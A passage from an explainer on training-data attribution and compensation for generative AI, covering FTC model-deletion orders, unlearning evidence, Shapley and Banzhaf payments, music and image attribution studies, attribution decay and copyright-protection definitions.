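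In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes an early case involving Cambridge Analytica, in which the order covered any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from illegally collected Facebook data. The FTC reached a similar settlement in 2021 with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete:

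- photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- numerical descriptions of faces, unless users had expressly consented to them
- any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with biometric information from the app's users

The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. In January 2022 it reported that it had deleted the models.

Orders like this cover stored data and models, and can be applied without estimating influence. A photograph counts even if removing it would change nothing, because the company used it. The company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the photograph was redundant. However, complying with the order also destroys whatever the model learned from lawful data.

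The FTC may now be moving away from this remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid, which it accused of giving nearly three million user photos to another company. The FTC barred OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but did not require anyone to delete data or models. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that on the same day Commissioner Mark Meador said people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained open.

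Clarifai, which received the photos, said in April that it had deleted them and any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

### What should a requester ask to see?

The evidence should match the aim of the request:

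| Aim | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Delete stored data | A sworn statement listing the datasets, backups and outside recipients, with deletion dates |
| Remove the data's effect on a model | The exact forget set, a description of the search for copies, and comparisons with models retrained without that set |
| Keep information out of outputs | Attempts to extract it through rephrased questions, other languages and deliberate efforts to get around the safeguards |
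| Remove an ability gained from the data | Results on new problems of the same kind, compared with those of a retrained model |
| Destroy the model | A sworn list of every model trained on the data, including later versions built from those models |

When a developer can't retrain the full model, *Position* suggests comparing the unlearned model with a checkpoint saved before training reached the forget set, or running a smaller experiment where retraining is feasible. The requester should also ask for a recovery test, in which the developer briefly fine-tunes both the unlearned model and the comparison model on harmless data. If the deleted information comes back only in the unlearned model, that model probably still retained some of the information's influence before fine-tuning.

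Developers should test a model's outputs in the ways people can use it. For a chatbot on a company's website, the developer should test the whole system, including its filters. If anyone can download the parameters, the developer should also test the model without filters and after further training, because users can do both. If testers fail to extract information, other methods might still work. Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators should expect reasonable best efforts from developers, since no method can guarantee perfect suppression.

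Maria should name both her page and her phone number in the request. She should ask the developer to search for other copies of the number and test whether the finished chatbot still gives it out. If she also objects to the use of her page, she needs separate evidence that the developer has removed the page's effect from the model.

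## How should credit be divided among creators whose works overlap?

Suppose the developer of an image generator wants to share 9 units of income among A, B and C from the earlier example, where A and B made nearly identical works and C's work is distinct. Leave-one-out payments give 3 units to C and nothing to A or B, while Shapley payments give each creator 3. Scaling up the leave-one-out payments to total 9 units doesn't help, because C has the only positive score and would get everything.

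### The four axioms behind the Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a total satisfies four axioms. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, use them as standards for paying copyright owners:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the total value.
- Symmetry: two creators who would add the same value to every group of other creators get the same payment.
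- Null player: a creator who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. A is not a null player, because A adds 6 to any group without B.
- Linearity: if two value functions add up, so do the payments. A creator's payment for two pictures is the sum of the payments for each.

Designers of a payment scheme may reasonably reject some of these axioms. Symmetry depends only on what each work adds to the model, so if B copied A's picture without permission, B still receives as much as A. The scheme could exclude B before dividing the money, in which case A would get 6 and C would get 3. A scheme that pays everyone whose work the developer used, whether or not it helped the model, violates the null player axiom.

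Efficiency is doubtful because the creators didn't build the model alone. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer as a player without whom the data are worth nothing. The developer's contribution is then the value of whichever creators have already joined. In the example, groups of 0, 1, 2 and 3 creators are worth 0, 5, 8 and 9 on average, so the developer gets the mean of these, 5.5, and the creators share the remaining 3.5. If the creators' contributions had simply added up to 9, the developer would have got half, 4.5. The overlap between A and B therefore benefits the developer.

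Linearity no longer holds once a scheme turns Shapley values into percentages. Suppose two songs sell for a dollar each. A and C have Shapley values of 8 and 2 for the first song, and 0 and 1 for the second. Dividing each dollar separately gives A $0.80 and C $1.20. Adding the values across songs before dividing the two dollars gives A $1.45 and C $0.55. A contract has to specify which method applies.

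Another approach ensures that no group of creators gets much less than it could have produced on its own. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) applies this idea to works that a model reads while answering a question, rather than to training data. Suppose an answer needs page P and either Q or R. The Shapley value gives P two thirds of the credit, and Q and R a sixth each. This approach instead gives P all the credit, because P and Q could have produced the whole answer without R, and P and R could have produced it without Q.

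Often no division satisfies every group. In those cases, Harris and colleagues use the least core, which minimizes the largest shortfall. It also gives A, B and C 3 each. A and B could each have produced 6 alone, so both fall short by 3, and no other division has a smaller maximum shortfall.

### Royalties based on the likelihood of an output

In the royalty scheme of Wang and colleagues, each copyright owner is one player, however many works they own. When a user pays for a picture, the value of a set of owners S depends on how likely a model trained on their works would be to generate that picture:

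V(S) = log₂ (probability after training on S and public-domain works / probability after training on public-domain works alone)

Each extra unit of value doubles the probability of the picture. If the example's units came from this formula, A's 6 would mean that training on A's work makes the picture 2⁶ = 64 times as likely, and C's 3 would mean 8 times as likely. An owner's share of the payment is their Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values counted as zero.

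An exact calculation needs a model for every subset of owners, which means 16 models for four owners, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Sampling the subsets reduces the number of models needed, and a developer can estimate average shares from a small fraction of sales. Even so, Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, because small ones would get tiny shares that training randomness could distort. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) describes this kind of payment as practical only for a few major data providers.

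Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on a model trained on paintings, which they fine-tuned on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. For a picture in one artist's style, that artist received the largest share of credit. When a prompt asked for a blend of styles, the artists in the blend received credit. In a similar test on text, they fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter language model on combinations of five collections. For a medical abstract, two collections of medical papers had high Shapley values, Wikipedia had a small positive value, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative one.

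These results are plausible, but they mostly show that the scheme favours the data that look most relevant. A simple similarity measure might do the same. The experiments also measure only what the owners' works added during fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also requested Coca-Cola and DHL logos from a model fine-tuned on four other brands' logos. The four owners got nearly equal shares, which the researchers consider reasonable because none owned the requested logo. But percentages don't show how little the owners contributed. If each owner's data made the logo only 1% more likely, each would still get a quarter of the money. A scheme could avoid this by paying less when the owners' combined contribution is small.

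### Tracing generated music to its training data

YouTube's Content ID system recognises copyrighted music in uploaded videos and passes the videos' income on to the owners. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes an equivalent for AI music, called Generative Content ID. A generated song usually contains no recording that a program could match, so the method estimates how much less likely the model would have been to generate the song if a particular piece had been missing from its training data. This score is a leave-one-out effect, not a Shapley value. The method then multiplies it by the song's use or income.

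Their larger experiment used 28,000 pieces of pop music, so measuring every effect directly would have taken 28,000 retrainings. They estimated the effects with TRAK and LoGRA instead, and tested the estimates much as the linear datamodeling score does, by retraining without random sets of pieces. The rank correlations were:

| Music | Training pieces | Generated pieces | TRAK | LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
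| Classical piano | 5,000 | 178 | 0.301 | 0.354 |
| Pop | 28,000 | 500 | 0.366 | 0.410 |

Because copyright cases depend on similarity, the researchers also tested three programs that measure how alike two pieces of music are. On the pop music, the programs' scores had correlations with retraining of only 0.014 to 0.068. The scores did agree with LoGRA's about the few most influential pieces. But LoGRA estimated that some pieces that sounded very similar to a generated song had made the model less likely to generate it, and ratings by human listeners showed the same pattern. The researchers then retrained the model without pieces that had high influence scores but did not sound similar. It predicted a generated song less well than when they had removed random pieces. A royalty scheme based on similarity would not have paid the owners of the dissimilar but influential pieces.

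*Computational Copyright* concludes that royalties based on attribution are feasible. A correlation of 0.41 is far better than chance, but it is weak support for paying individual musicians. The test sums the scores of many pieces, so errors on single pieces can cancel out. A and B would receive nothing even if the leave-one-out scores were perfect. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) finds that royalties suit creators whose contributions a platform can measure precisely, while fixed fees are better when attribution is noisy. It concludes that current audio attribution is too noisy to track even creators with highly identifiable styles.

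The rule for turning scores into money also matters. In a simulation with the pop music, Deng, Jiang and colleagues applied three payment rules to the same attribution scores. When only the highest-scoring piece for each generated song was paid, the best-paid 1% of training pieces received 59.6% of the money. When the top 500 pieces for each song split the money equally, the best-paid 1% received 2.6%. When the same 500 were paid in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the ranking, their share was 10.8%.

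### Paying for a whole group

Unlearning is another way to estimate how much training data contributed to a model's output. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, use it to look for the individual pieces that contributed most to a generated song. *GUDA* uses it to estimate the contribution of whole groups of training examples.

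For each group, GUDA copies the full model and briefly fine-tunes the copy to behave as if it had never been trained on the group. It then compares how likely the full model and the copy are to generate a given picture. The exact probabilities take too long to compute, so it uses a lower bound on their logarithms. A developer can make the copies once and reuse them for every picture.

The researchers compared GUDA with retraining on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and on pictures in different art styles:

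| | Photographs | Art styles |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | 10 | 16 |
| Generated pictures | 2,048 | 320 |
| GUDA names the same top group as retraining | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| A similarity measure names the same top group | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Total time for GUDA | 2 h 2 min | 8 h 54 min |
| Total time for retraining | 207 h 47 min | 46 h 8 min |

On the photographs, GUDA was about 100 times faster than retraining, but on the art styles it was only about 5 times faster. For the styles, "retraining" meant fine-tuning an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion, without one style, which takes much less time than training from scratch. Leaving a style out of fine-tuning can't show what that style contributed if Stable Diffusion had already learned it.

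GUDA was better than the similarity measure at finding the top group, but its top group differed from retraining's for more than half of the art pictures. Its full rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.25 with those from retraining in both tests. Using it to divide money among all 16 styles would be much riskier than using it to find a likely main contributor.

A group-removal score could help a developer negotiate with an agency over its whole catalogue, but it does not show how the agency should divide the money among its artists. If one agency represents both A and B, its score is 6, but that does not determine either artist's share. If different agencies represent them, each agency's score is 0. The groups in GUDA also can't overlap, although a real picture may belong to an artist, a style and a publisher's catalogue at once. The GUDA paper leaves overlapping groups to future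 work.

### Shapley values from a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by calculating credit while the model trains. At each training step, the players are the examples in the current batch, and the value is how much they lower the loss on a chosen output. Because each step is small, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

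credit for one step = learning rate × (gradient of the example · gradient of the output)

The learning rate sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the gradients (2, 2) and (3, 1) from the earlier influence-function calculation, the credit is 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. An example's total credit is the sum of its credit over all the steps that used it. With enough memory, the fastest version takes about as long as ordinary training. On GPT-2, the approximation was usually within 10% of the actual change in loss at a single step.

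One study found that a training text still earned substantial credit for an output that completely rewrote it and kept only the topic. The study argues that some owners deserve royalties even when an output doesn't closely resemble their work.

This method gives a Shapley value, but for a different value function from the one used in retraining. Each step starts from parameters that all the earlier data helped to shape, so the method doesn't measure how training would have gone without a particular owner. With the simple formula, an example's total credit equals its score under the ideal form of TracIn, so most of the credit goes to whichever of A and B the model sees first. Their payments would then depend on how the data was shuffled. Averaging over several runs would reduce the difference, but it would also lose much of the method's computational advantage.

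*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the developer must choose the outputs before training starts. Royalties are due on outputs that users request later, so the developer would have to use stand-ins, such as outputs from an earlier model. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while many developers use the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, found a correlation of only about 0.11 between scores based on plain gradient descent and the true contributions under Adam, so a developer who trains with Adam needs a formula designed for it.

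### How copying raises an owner's payment

Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest but warn that an owner could get a larger royalty by submitting several copies of the same data. Suppose B's owner submits two copies. A and the two copies of B are now three substitutes, and whichever joins first adds 6. Each has a one in three chance of joining first, so each gets 2. B's owner therefore gets 4 instead of 3, and A's payment falls from 3 to 2, although the model is no better.

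Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that an owner's total Shapley payment never falls when they add one exact copy, as long as returns are diminishing, meaning that a work adds less to a larger group. They compare this with the Banzhaf value, which averages what a work adds over all groups of the others, giving every group equal weight. Unlike the Shapley value, it doesn't satisfy efficiency. In the example, C always gets 3, and the other payments are:

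| Copies submitted by B's owner | Shapley: B's owner | Shapley: A | Banzhaf: B's owner | Banzhaf: A | B's owner's share of all Banzhaf payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 37.5% |

A second copy doesn't change the Banzhaf payment to B's owner, and a third lowers it. But this protects against copying only if the developer pays the Banzhaf values themselves. A second copy also halves A's payment, so the total falls from 9 to 7.5. If the developer instead divides a fixed 9 units in proportion to the Banzhaf values, B's owner gains from copying, receiving 3.6 units rather than 3.

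Leave-one-out payments don't reward exact copies. If C's owner submitted a second copy of C, C's payment would fall from 3 to 0. In this example, the least core rewards copying as much as the Shapley value does, paying B's owner 4 for two copies.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) changes the value function instead. In its experiment, one party had pictures of the digits 0 and 8, and the other had pictures of 2 and 8. The second party then added four copies of its dataset. When the value was the model's accuracy, each copy increased the copying party's combined Shapley payment and reduced the honest party's. With the new value function, their payments stayed equal.

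A simpler precaution is to treat each owner as one player and remove duplicates before calculating payments. This stops someone from earning more by uploading the same picture twice under one name, but not by using false names or making altered versions that a duplicate search would miss. Removing near-copies also requires deciding how to treat A and B, who may have made similar works independently.

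Owners can also manipulate attribution without copying. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without handing over their data, as hospitals might do to protect patient records. In the main experiments, one of ten participants tried to inflate its measured contribution. It rose from last place to between second and seventh in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In one case its share grew from 5.5% to 16.8%.

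The model's accuracy fell by at most 4.4 percentage points and rose in three of the nine cases, so checking accuracy alone might not reveal the manipulation. Where accuracy rose, the participant may have earned some of its extra credit. The manipulation worked against leave-one-out scores as well as Shapley values, and a standard filter for suspicious updates almost never detected it. Gao and colleagues know of no defence designed for this problem. Until one exists, participants paid by measured contribution have to trust one another or find a way to audit the data behind each contribution.

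### Who chooses the value function and the owners?

Shapley's axioms determine how to divide a value, but somebody else has to decide what counts as value. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of a probability because nobody knows how much income a model trained on each subset of owners would have earned. Income might not follow that logarithm. Suppose the scheme instead measured the increase in the probability itself. In the example, A or B makes the picture 64 times as likely and C makes it 8 times as likely, so the full data make it 512 times as likely. The Shapley shares become:

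| Value function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Increase in the probability | 20.5% | 20.5% | 58.9% |

With the logarithm, C always adds 3. With the probability itself, C's eightfold increase is worth much more after A or B has made the picture 64 times as likely. Both rows describe the same models and satisfy the same axioms, but C has good reason to prefer the probability, while A and B would prefer the logarithm. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* notes that people have yet to agree on a fair measure or how to convert it into money.

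Payments also depend on who counts as one owner. If A and B sign with the same record label, the label's Shapley payment is 6, the same as their separate payments combined. But if an independent artist, D, makes a third near-copy, A, B and D would get 2 each as separate players. If the label counted as one player, it and D would get 3 each. A and B would then lose 1 between them by joining the label, so they would want the contract to count them separately.

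The players can include more than creators. *AME* (2026) divides credit for a generated image among the training pictures, the base model and the fine-tuning, using a measure of similarity to a target image. If all three were indispensable, each would get a third of the value, and the artists would have to share the training pictures' third, however many of them there were. The use of similarity is also a concern, because the music experiments found that similarity was a poor guide to influence.

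Even when everyone agrees on a value function, small errors in estimating it can move a lot of money. In an example from Harris and colleagues with 20 creators, an answer requires the work of the first ten, but the estimate wrongly implies that the work of the other ten would also have been enough on its own. The estimate is wrong for fewer than one in a thousand of the possible groups, yet under both the least core and the Shapley value, half the money goes to creators who should get nothing. An audit of randomly chosen groups would probably miss the error, so auditors should also check the groups that most affect payments.

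According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Parallel, a startup that builds a search engine for AI agents, recently launched Index, a programme to pay publishers and independent creators when agents use their work. Index bases the payments on estimated Shapley values. Before signing up, a newspaper would need to know how Parallel measures the value of an answer, and whether it treats the newspaper as one source or each article as a separate source.

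## What follows if removing any one artist changes nothing?

Leave-one-out payments gave A and B nothing because each had a near-copy in the training data. In a large enough training set, most artists may be in the same position. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found that the more pictures an image generator trains on, the less a generated picture changes when they remove one training picture, or even everything by one artist. They call this attribution decay.

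According to MIT's announcement of the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai concludes that it makes little sense to attribute such an output to any one piece of training data. It does not necessarily follow that no artist is responsible for the output.

### Switching off the parts that saw an artist

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly estimating how much of the current image is noise and removing some of it. An ordinary diffusion model uses one network for this, so the only exact way to remove an artist's influence is to retrain without their work. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, instead trained an ensemble of 22 or 24 networks, each on a different selection of about half the data, and averaged their estimates. To remove an artist, they switched off every network trained on the artist's work and used the remaining networks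 to generate the picture again from the same noise.

Switching off networks must not remove a second artist by accident. With four networks and six artists, it is enough to give each artist a different pair:

| Artist | Networks that saw the artist's work | Networks left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| V | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| W | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| X | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
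| Y | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| Z | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

Removing U leaves networks 3 and 4, and each of the other five artists is in the training data of at least one of them. With 22 networks and each artist in 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible combinations, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands.

The networks that remain have never seen U's work, so the removal is exact. But dropping the other networks also halves the ensemble and leaves V with one network instead of two. These changes probably make the new picture differ more from the original, so they don't explain why pictures in the large ensembles hardly change.

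### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford generate a picture, then make a new version of it without each source in turn. They define

counterfactual radius = the largest distance between the picture and any version made without one source

If removing three artists in turn moves a picture by 2, 5 and 1, its radius is 5. A radius of zero means that no single removal changes the picture, and Dai and Gifford call such a picture "unattributable". Exact zeros are rare. In a 2024 experiment with black-and-white digits, they found 14 among 3,731 generated pictures. For most pictures they use a looser standard, "nearly unattributable", which requires the radius to be below some threshold. Somebody has to choose the threshold and the measure of distance.

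The 2026 study trained 24 ensembles on sets of between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in data divides the radius by the same factor. If ten times the data halved it, a hundred times the data would cut it to a quarter.

*Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a Kaptur article by the image-licensing consultant Paul Melcher, reports that a source was every photograph of one person in six ensembles and every work by one artist in two. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match in the training data was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing everything by Campin changed the picture substantially. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas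 Jones left a similar test picture essentially unchanged.

To test whether switching off networks caused the decay, the researchers trained 1,282 separate models on small sets of handwritten digits, and the decay was still there. It also persisted in models that respond to text prompts or to a requested class, when the number of passes through the data was fixed, and under four measures of similarity.

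Another control held the removed share of the data fixed, and the decay persisted, so dilution alone can't explain it. Dilution was a possible explanation because one picture in 256 is a much larger share than one in 160,000. If 1,000 artists each contributed a separate thousandth of a generated picture, removing one would barely matter, but removing 1% of them would always remove 1% of the picture, however large the training set. Redundancy fits the result better, because in a larger training set the remaining pictures can supply more of what the removed ones supplied.

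The study covers only diffusion models, and MIT describes the question for large language models as open. Commercial generators aren't built as ensembles like these, although the ensembles' pictures were about as good as those from 24 conventional models. The largest training set had 162,770 images, while commercial models train on around a billion, so any claim about those models is an extrapolation. Melcher adds that, as the researchers note, commercial models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs.

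### From "no single artist" to "no artist"

In the earlier example C still had a leave-one-out effect of 3. If a fourth artist, E, makes a near-copy of C's work, nobody has one:

| Removed | Value left | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one artist | 9 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 6 |
| C and E | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 9 |

Removing all four artists shows that this output depends on them completely. Removing them one at a time would miss that dependence, because each removal leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, voters collectively decide an election won by 1,000 votes, even though no single vote changes the result.

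Dai accepts the point about the whole group. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, he told the artist Yavuz (2026) that without any artwork "obviously the model wouldn't exist". The 2024 paper also lists the failure to remove several sources together as a limitation. In one of its experiments, removing a whole class of images, such as all the pictures of one digit, generally made the model generate that class less often.

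The researchers' explanation of the decay also makes large group effects more likely. They conjecture that important features recur so often in the training data that removing one source leaves plenty of others that contain them. Melcher reports that the researchers themselves infer from this that removing duplicates from a training set might make outputs easier to attribute. In the example, deleting B raises A's effect from 0 to 6. Developers usually remove duplicates to stop models from memorising pictures. A hundred copies of a picture in the training data could therefore cause a model to reproduce it exactly, even though removing any one copy would change nothing.

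Redundancy also complicates another of the study's findings. The researchers tested the common method of tracing an output to the training picture it most resembles. They counted a match as correct only if removing that one source changed the output, and by this standard the method was wrong nearly every time on the largest training sets. This is a good reason not to treat resemblance as proof that one picture was necessary. But an output that looks like A's work would count as a false match because B can replace A, and a match with B would be false for the same reason. The music experiments, which removed random sets of pieces, are better evidence that resemblance is a poor guide to influence.

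Dai and Gifford show that in large training sets, often no single source is necessary for a particular output. The artists as a group, or a smaller group with a common style, may still have contributed to it. To find out, someone would have to remove whole groups of related works and measure how the output changes.

### Could a company use this in court?

To win a copyright case in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the output is substantially similar to it. Dai and Gifford suggested in 2024 that unattributable pictures might get around this rule, because a model can generate them without access to any given work. They call each version made without a source a "certificate of non-attributability". A company accused of copying A could produce the same picture from a model trained without A's work.

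This is the strongest use of their result, because the experiment tests a specific accusation and the removal is exact rather than estimated. Gifford thinks companies should redesign their models so they can show they aren't making derivatives of individual people's work. Melcher describes how they could do this by generating many pictures, measuring the radius of each and keeping only those below a threshold.

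But Bogen and colleagues reject this defence because copies of the work may remain in the training data. The defence would defeat A and B separately, even though the output depends on having at least one of them. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann had also rejected this kind of argument. In a passage quoted in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025), they say that copying from the plaintiff is still infringement even if the defendant would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else.

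Grimmelmann told MIT that reliable attribution would show whether a similarity comes from copying or coincidence, but that the new study gives reason to think attribution will fail for interesting models. Courts would then need other ways to assess copying. On this view, a failed attribution test doesn't settle the question of copying in the company's favour.

Yavuz argues that the finding is about outputs, while many artists object to the training itself. A company could show that an output doesn't depend on any one artist and still be liable for how it trained the model. He adds that removing every David Hockney painting might not stop a model from producing something like *A Bigger Splash*, because parodies of it could remain in the data, much as Maria's phone number remained on her club's page.

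Melcher complains that the defence rewards scale, because a company that takes enough pictures makes each of them dispensable. Dai also called it "sort of ironic" that more infringement in training would make the output less infringing. The headline of Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* adds that the study makes such proof "impossible". That is too strong, because the study didn't test whether a company took the work, and training records could prove that without any analysis of outputs.

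### A copyright guarantee based on leaving out one work

Computer scientists had put a similar comparison into a definition of copyright protection before this study. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a model near access-free if its outputs are almost as likely under a "safe" model that never had access to the work in question. For every prompt, every output and every copyrighted work C,

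P(output from the model) ≤ 2^k × P(output from a safe model trained without C)

where k is a number of bits and a smaller k gives more protection. If the safe model would produce something substantially similar to C once in a billion attempts and k is 10, the real model can do so at most about once in a million.

One way to build such a model is to split the data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescales them to add up to 100%. Here model 1 has memorised a copyrighted picture that model 2 has never seen:

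| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted picture | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| A new landscape | 30% | 49.9% | 30% | 59.9% |
| A new portrait | 20% | 50% | 20% | 39.9% |

The copyrighted picture now appears 0.2% of the time, twice as often as under the model trained without it, so k is about 1 for this prompt. But if the other half contains a near-copy, both models may produce the picture 50% of the time, and the method then offers no protection. Vyas and colleagues define the leave-one-out safe model as one trained without any of the data containing C, so removing one file may not be enough. Cohen acknowledges that finding all of that data in a huge training set may be impractical.

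Cohen also proves that near access-free models can allow verbatim copying even without this problem. Suppose that, for some prompt, model 1 always produces the copyrighted picture. Its other outputs have a probability of zero, so taking the smaller probabilities leaves only the picture, at 0.1%. Rescaling turns that into 100%. The guarantee still holds, because k can vary between prompts and is about 10 bits for this one. Cohen shows that a prompt containing only a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, can cause this. Even a small fixed k doesn't prevent copying if users can send many prompts, because each answer can reveal a little more of the training data.

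Cohen's proposed replacement, clean-room protection, considers training data without the work or anything derived from it. If a user would have been unlikely to copy the work in that case, the user should also be unlikely to copy it with the real model. Cohen proves that differentially private training provides this protection, as long as the developer has first dealt with copyrighted expression that appears in several items. For A and B, the result would depend on whether B derived the picture from A or made it independently.

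### Crediting every work that matters

*Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) proposes a condition, called counterfactual credit attribution, for when a model may leave a work uncredited. The model produces an output and a list of credited works. Whenever the list omits a work, the output and the list must be distributed almost as they would be if that work had never been in the data, where "almost" has the same (ε, δ) meaning as in unlearning. A model that credits every work meets this condition automatically, but the condition requires differential privacy if the model never credits any.

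This condition handles near-copies better than the counterfactual radius does. Suppose a model produces a certain picture if its data include either of two near-copies, A or B. A rule that meets the condition must credit at least one of them. If it credited neither, removing A would make B necessary, so B would have to be added to the list and the list would change. The rule can credit A alone or choose between A and B by coin toss. The condition therefore ensures that somebody gets credit but doesn't determine who, and the credit can't be split as a Shapley payment can.

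Even under this condition, a large group of uncredited works can have a large effect. With an ε of 0.01, removing one uncredited work may change the probability of an output by about 1%. If no works are credited, removing 1,000 could change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. Livni and colleagues point out that some methods satisfy a stronger condition, under which removing any set of uncredited items changes nothing. Support vector machines can do this by crediting the few examples that determine the boundary between classes.

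In *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) proved that two difficulties arise because language models produce text one token at a time. Both concern documents that a model receives when someone uses it, such as pages retrieved from a database, rather than its training data.

Cohen and Zhang show that combining the lists of credits for each token can fail even if every list satisfies the condition perfectly. Their example has one document and two tokens, x and y. The first token is x 1% of the time and y 99% of the time, whether or not the model has the document. After x, a model without the document always writes y. A model with the document writes x half the time and credits the document, and otherwise writes y without credit. After y, both models always write x, but the model with the document credits it even though it makes no difference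 there.

| Text | Probability with the document | Credits the document? | Probability without the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0.5% | Yes | 0% |
| xy | 0.5% | No | 1% |
| yx | 99% | Yes | 99% |

Whenever the model gives no credit, the text is xy. Without the document, it would be xy only 1% of the time. The complete text therefore violates the condition unless ε is at least ln(100), about 4.6, or δ is large. Making x rarer as a first token can make the violation arbitrarily large.

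The other approach is to add credit to an existing model without changing the text it produces or crediting documents much more often than necessary. Cohen and Zhang prove that, with δ = 0, the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the text. They construct models in which the document affects only the token that follows one secret string. A string of 50 binary digits has about 10^15 possible values. A system that gave credit correctly would reveal the string through its pattern of credits, so it would have to find the string.

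This worst case applies to systems that can only query the model. Access to the model's internal workings, or a positive δ, might make the task easier. Cohen and Zhang also question the definition. In their constructed models, the document has almost no effect on the text, but the condition still requires the model to credit the document a fixed share of the time.

Applying the definition to the training process would produce one list of credits for the whole model, but an artist wants to know about a particular picture. Cohen and Zhang expect a version that credits training data for individual outputs to be harder, and leave it to future work.

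## Does fair payment depend on influence over the model at all?

Removing an artist's work and finding no change in the model doesn't settle whether the artist should get any money, because influence is only one possible reason to pay. A developer might also owe something for copying a work without permission, or for taking its author's customers. A government might want to fund works that nobody has created yet. Each reason compares what happened with a different alternative:

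| Reason to pay | Alternative | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the model | The model trained without the work | The change in the model's outputs or value |
| Use without permission | The developer asked first, then either paid or did without the work | Whether the developer copied the work, and the price of a licence |
| Market loss | The author's market without AI | The author's lost profits |
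| Support for future creation | A future in which creators get no payment | How much new work the money would bring about |

Only the first comparison needs training-data attribution. The second is the basis of *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, an essay that proposes an exclusive right to license works for AI training. Copyright holders could use this "learnright" to claim a share of the revenue from systems that learn from their work.

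### Two authors with opposite claims

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on Ruth's hiking guide and Omar's grammar of a rare language. Hundreds of other guides in the training data describe the same paths, so a model retrained without Ruth's guide would give the same answers. But hikers now ask the chatbot instead of buying guides, and Ruth's yearly profit falls from $20,000 to $12,000.

Omar's grammar is the only one of its kind. The chatbot translates 80% of test sentences correctly with it and only 30% without it. University libraries still buy the grammar, so Omar's profit stays at $3,000.

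| Rule | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the leave-one-out effect | Nothing | A payment for the 50-point gain |
| Pay a flat fee for each work used | The fee | The same fee |
| Pay for lost profits | $8,000 | Nothing |
| Pay to support future creation | Enough to keep the guide up to date | Nothing, if Omar has retired |

A Shapley royalty would pay Ruth a little, but the amount would be unrelated to the $8,000. If attribution decay also occurs in commercial models, many creators are in Ruth's position.

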